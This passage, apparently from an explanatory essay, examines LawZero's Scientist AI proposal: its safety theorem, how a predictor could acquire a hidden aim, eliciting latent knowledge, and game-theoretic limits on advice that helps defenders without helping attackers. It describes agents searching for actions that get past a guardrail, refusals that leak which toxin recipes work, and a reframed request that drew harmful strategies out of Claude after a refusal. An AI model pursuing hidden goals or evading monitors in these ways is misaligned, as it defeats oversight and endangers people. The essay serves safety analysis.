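An appendix gives a similar argument based on geometry. As an example of its simplest case, with invented numbers, suppose a predictor's total squared error is spread at random over a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for H. Those 10,000 would receive about 1% of the error on average. If the predictor is dangerous only when they receive at least 10%, the chance that it is dangerous is below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

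The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training signal distinguishes dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. Training could still favour the dangerous ones, but only if dangerousness happened to correlate with something training responds to, such as the slope of the loss.

### One cause for many errors

The argument is weakest in assuming that the errors would have to line up by chance. A network's answers all come from the same weights, so one fault can produce thousands of errors. If a predictor misclassifies gentle, flattering manipulation as kindness, it might pass all 10,000 of the chatbot's messages. The chance of that would be the chance of a single fault, which could easily be one in 100.

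Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence in the theorem, and they accept that their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. They also require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, so that a widespread misunderstanding would raise the loss. That should help with the kinds of faults the designers anticipated. But predictors with very different faults can have the same total loss, and the theorem requires dangerous ones to be rare in every band of loss, including fairly low ones.

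R is also hard to measure at low loss, where it matters most. Almost no network with random weights predicts well, so developers could generate enormous numbers of them without finding one in a low-loss band. They could instead search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

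A predictor might also acquire an aim while learning to predict well. Choosing which explanations to consider takes some planning, and a part of the network that does this planning could learn to pursue something else, much as the coin-collecting program learned to run to the right. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a part would have to either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause coordinated errors about harm, and that the theorem covers those errors whatever their cause. Their reply therefore depends again on C and R. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would fail in the same kinds of ways as agentic AI and that the method has practical and theoretical shortcomings.

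### Truth and what people would say

Another difficulty, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network may contain information about what is true and still output what a person would say. Suppose a factory's reports always state that its waste is harmless. One predictor has learned to judge whether the waste is harmless, while another has learned to predict what the reports will state. They give the same answer until the reports are false.

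The separate formats for facts and claims are meant to prevent this confusion by letting a user ask about the waste itself rather than what anyone said about it. But the predictor still has to learn that the factual format means "true" in fields where it has seen few recorded facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this from having to explain many texts at once. Toxic waste would also explain the dead fish and the complaints downstream, which a predictor of reports would have to explain another way. They present this as an assumption for experiments to test, and acknowledge that a network might contain information it can't express in words.

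Researchers can test this assumption on a fairly small scale. They could give a predictor pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert something or report that somebody said it. They could also check that a statement gets the same probability after translation, or that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities. If a predictor failed such tests in fields where people know the answers, researchers would have little reason to trust its estimates of harm in unfamiliar situations.

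For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that does not depend on C. They argue that with enough computing power, Q approaches the ideal posterior, so if the posterior's guarded answers are safe, the predictor's answers become safe as well. However, this result applies only in the limit, and any real predictor will stop training before reaching it.

### What the argument leaves out

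The safety argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not errors caused by too little data or computing power. If the dataset contains no sign that a drug damages the heart after twenty years, the ideal posterior will underestimate the danger, and a predictor that matches it perfectly will rate the drug as safe. The argument also leaves out attacks through the system's questions or training data, and interactions between predictors. Designers still have to choose a definition of harm, H. Bengio and colleagues observe that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one is enough here because their predictor does not optimise for H.

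Deliberate misuse is also outside its scope. The guardrail may block a question about a toxin, but the predictor without it is very close to the two-line program that worried Karnofsky in 2011. Someone with a copy could write a loop that submits a million recipes and keeps the one the predictor rates most likely to work, even though the predictor has no goals and answers honestly every time.

The same kind of loop could turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor inside one, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. The economic pressure towards agents therefore affects this project too. People can at least inspect goals that the surrounding code supplies openly, but the July argument does not show that the whole system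 would be safe.

It also reports no experiments on a trained predictor. The predictor is supposed to be trained from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to pay for much of the training that other developers have already done. Retraining an existing model on the new kind of data would be cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this to gather evidence. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

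Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This is more modest than replacing those systems, and a better way to start, because developers could compare its warnings with those of existing monitors. But the systems it checked could still have goals, and a guardrail's mistakes matter more when an agent is looking for actions that will get past it.

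### Advice that also helps an attacker

Some dangers would remain even if LawZero succeeded completely. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI that doesn't know who is asking can help people with good intentions without also helping people with bad ones. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for strategies to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they said that a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy and asked what to watch for, it described several strategies, which a bully could also use. A cleverer answer might help only the victim, and the October paper investigates this with game theory.

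Its main model has a defender and an attacker whose interests are completely opposed. Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth 3 and 1, and a thief can break into one of them. The guard's best strategy is to watch the richer warehouse with probability 3/4, so that the thief steals 0.75 on average from either. The thief's best strategy is to break into the richer warehouse with probability 1/4.

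Anyone can solve this example on paper. In a game with an enormous number of options, both sides may lack the computing power to find their best strategies and need an AI's advice. Mattsson and colleagues proved that in almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is thought to be much easier than starting from nothing. Suppose, then, that the attacker can solve linear equations and everything the defender can solve. The following cannot all be true:

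- The advice always lets the defender find the best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to find the best strategy.
- The defender and the attacker receive the same advice.

The proof doesn't depend on what the AI wants, so it applies to a predictor that wants nothing. Mattsson and colleagues name Scientist AI as a prominent proposal for an oracle. They object that an oracle that helps defenders more than attackers has to determine whom to help, so somebody must already have given it the right values. In Scientist AI, the designers would give it those values when they chose H.

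The theorem concerns an adviser that is always as helpful as possible. One that holds back a little might prevent a lot of harm, but the theorem doesn't measure how much. In another of the paper's games, the AI knows which of four equally likely situations the players are in. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI always tells everyone the situation, the defender's average payoff is 0.5, the same as with no advice. If it announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender's average rises to 0.75 and the attacker learns nothing useful.

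A guardrail tries to withhold information, but silence can also reveal it. In one example, an AI can prove to an attacker that a defender is strong, which prevents an attack. Whenever the AI says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. Having the AI on the defender's side lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

LawZero's guardrail could have the same problem. If it released a figure of 1% for a toxin recipe that would fail and "noprediction" for one that would work, a user could learn from the refusals which recipes work. The rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so any harm the refusal causes is part of the baseline and doesn't count against refusing. The designers could make the guardrail refuse every question about making toxins, but then chemists with good reasons to ask would get no answers either, much like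 biologists using Fable 5 at its launch.

The alternative is to find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users in advance, or asking follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully. But an attacker may invent a convincing story, or behave well for several conversations to get valuable advice later. How well this works depends on what the system can verify and how much effort the advice is worth to the attacker.
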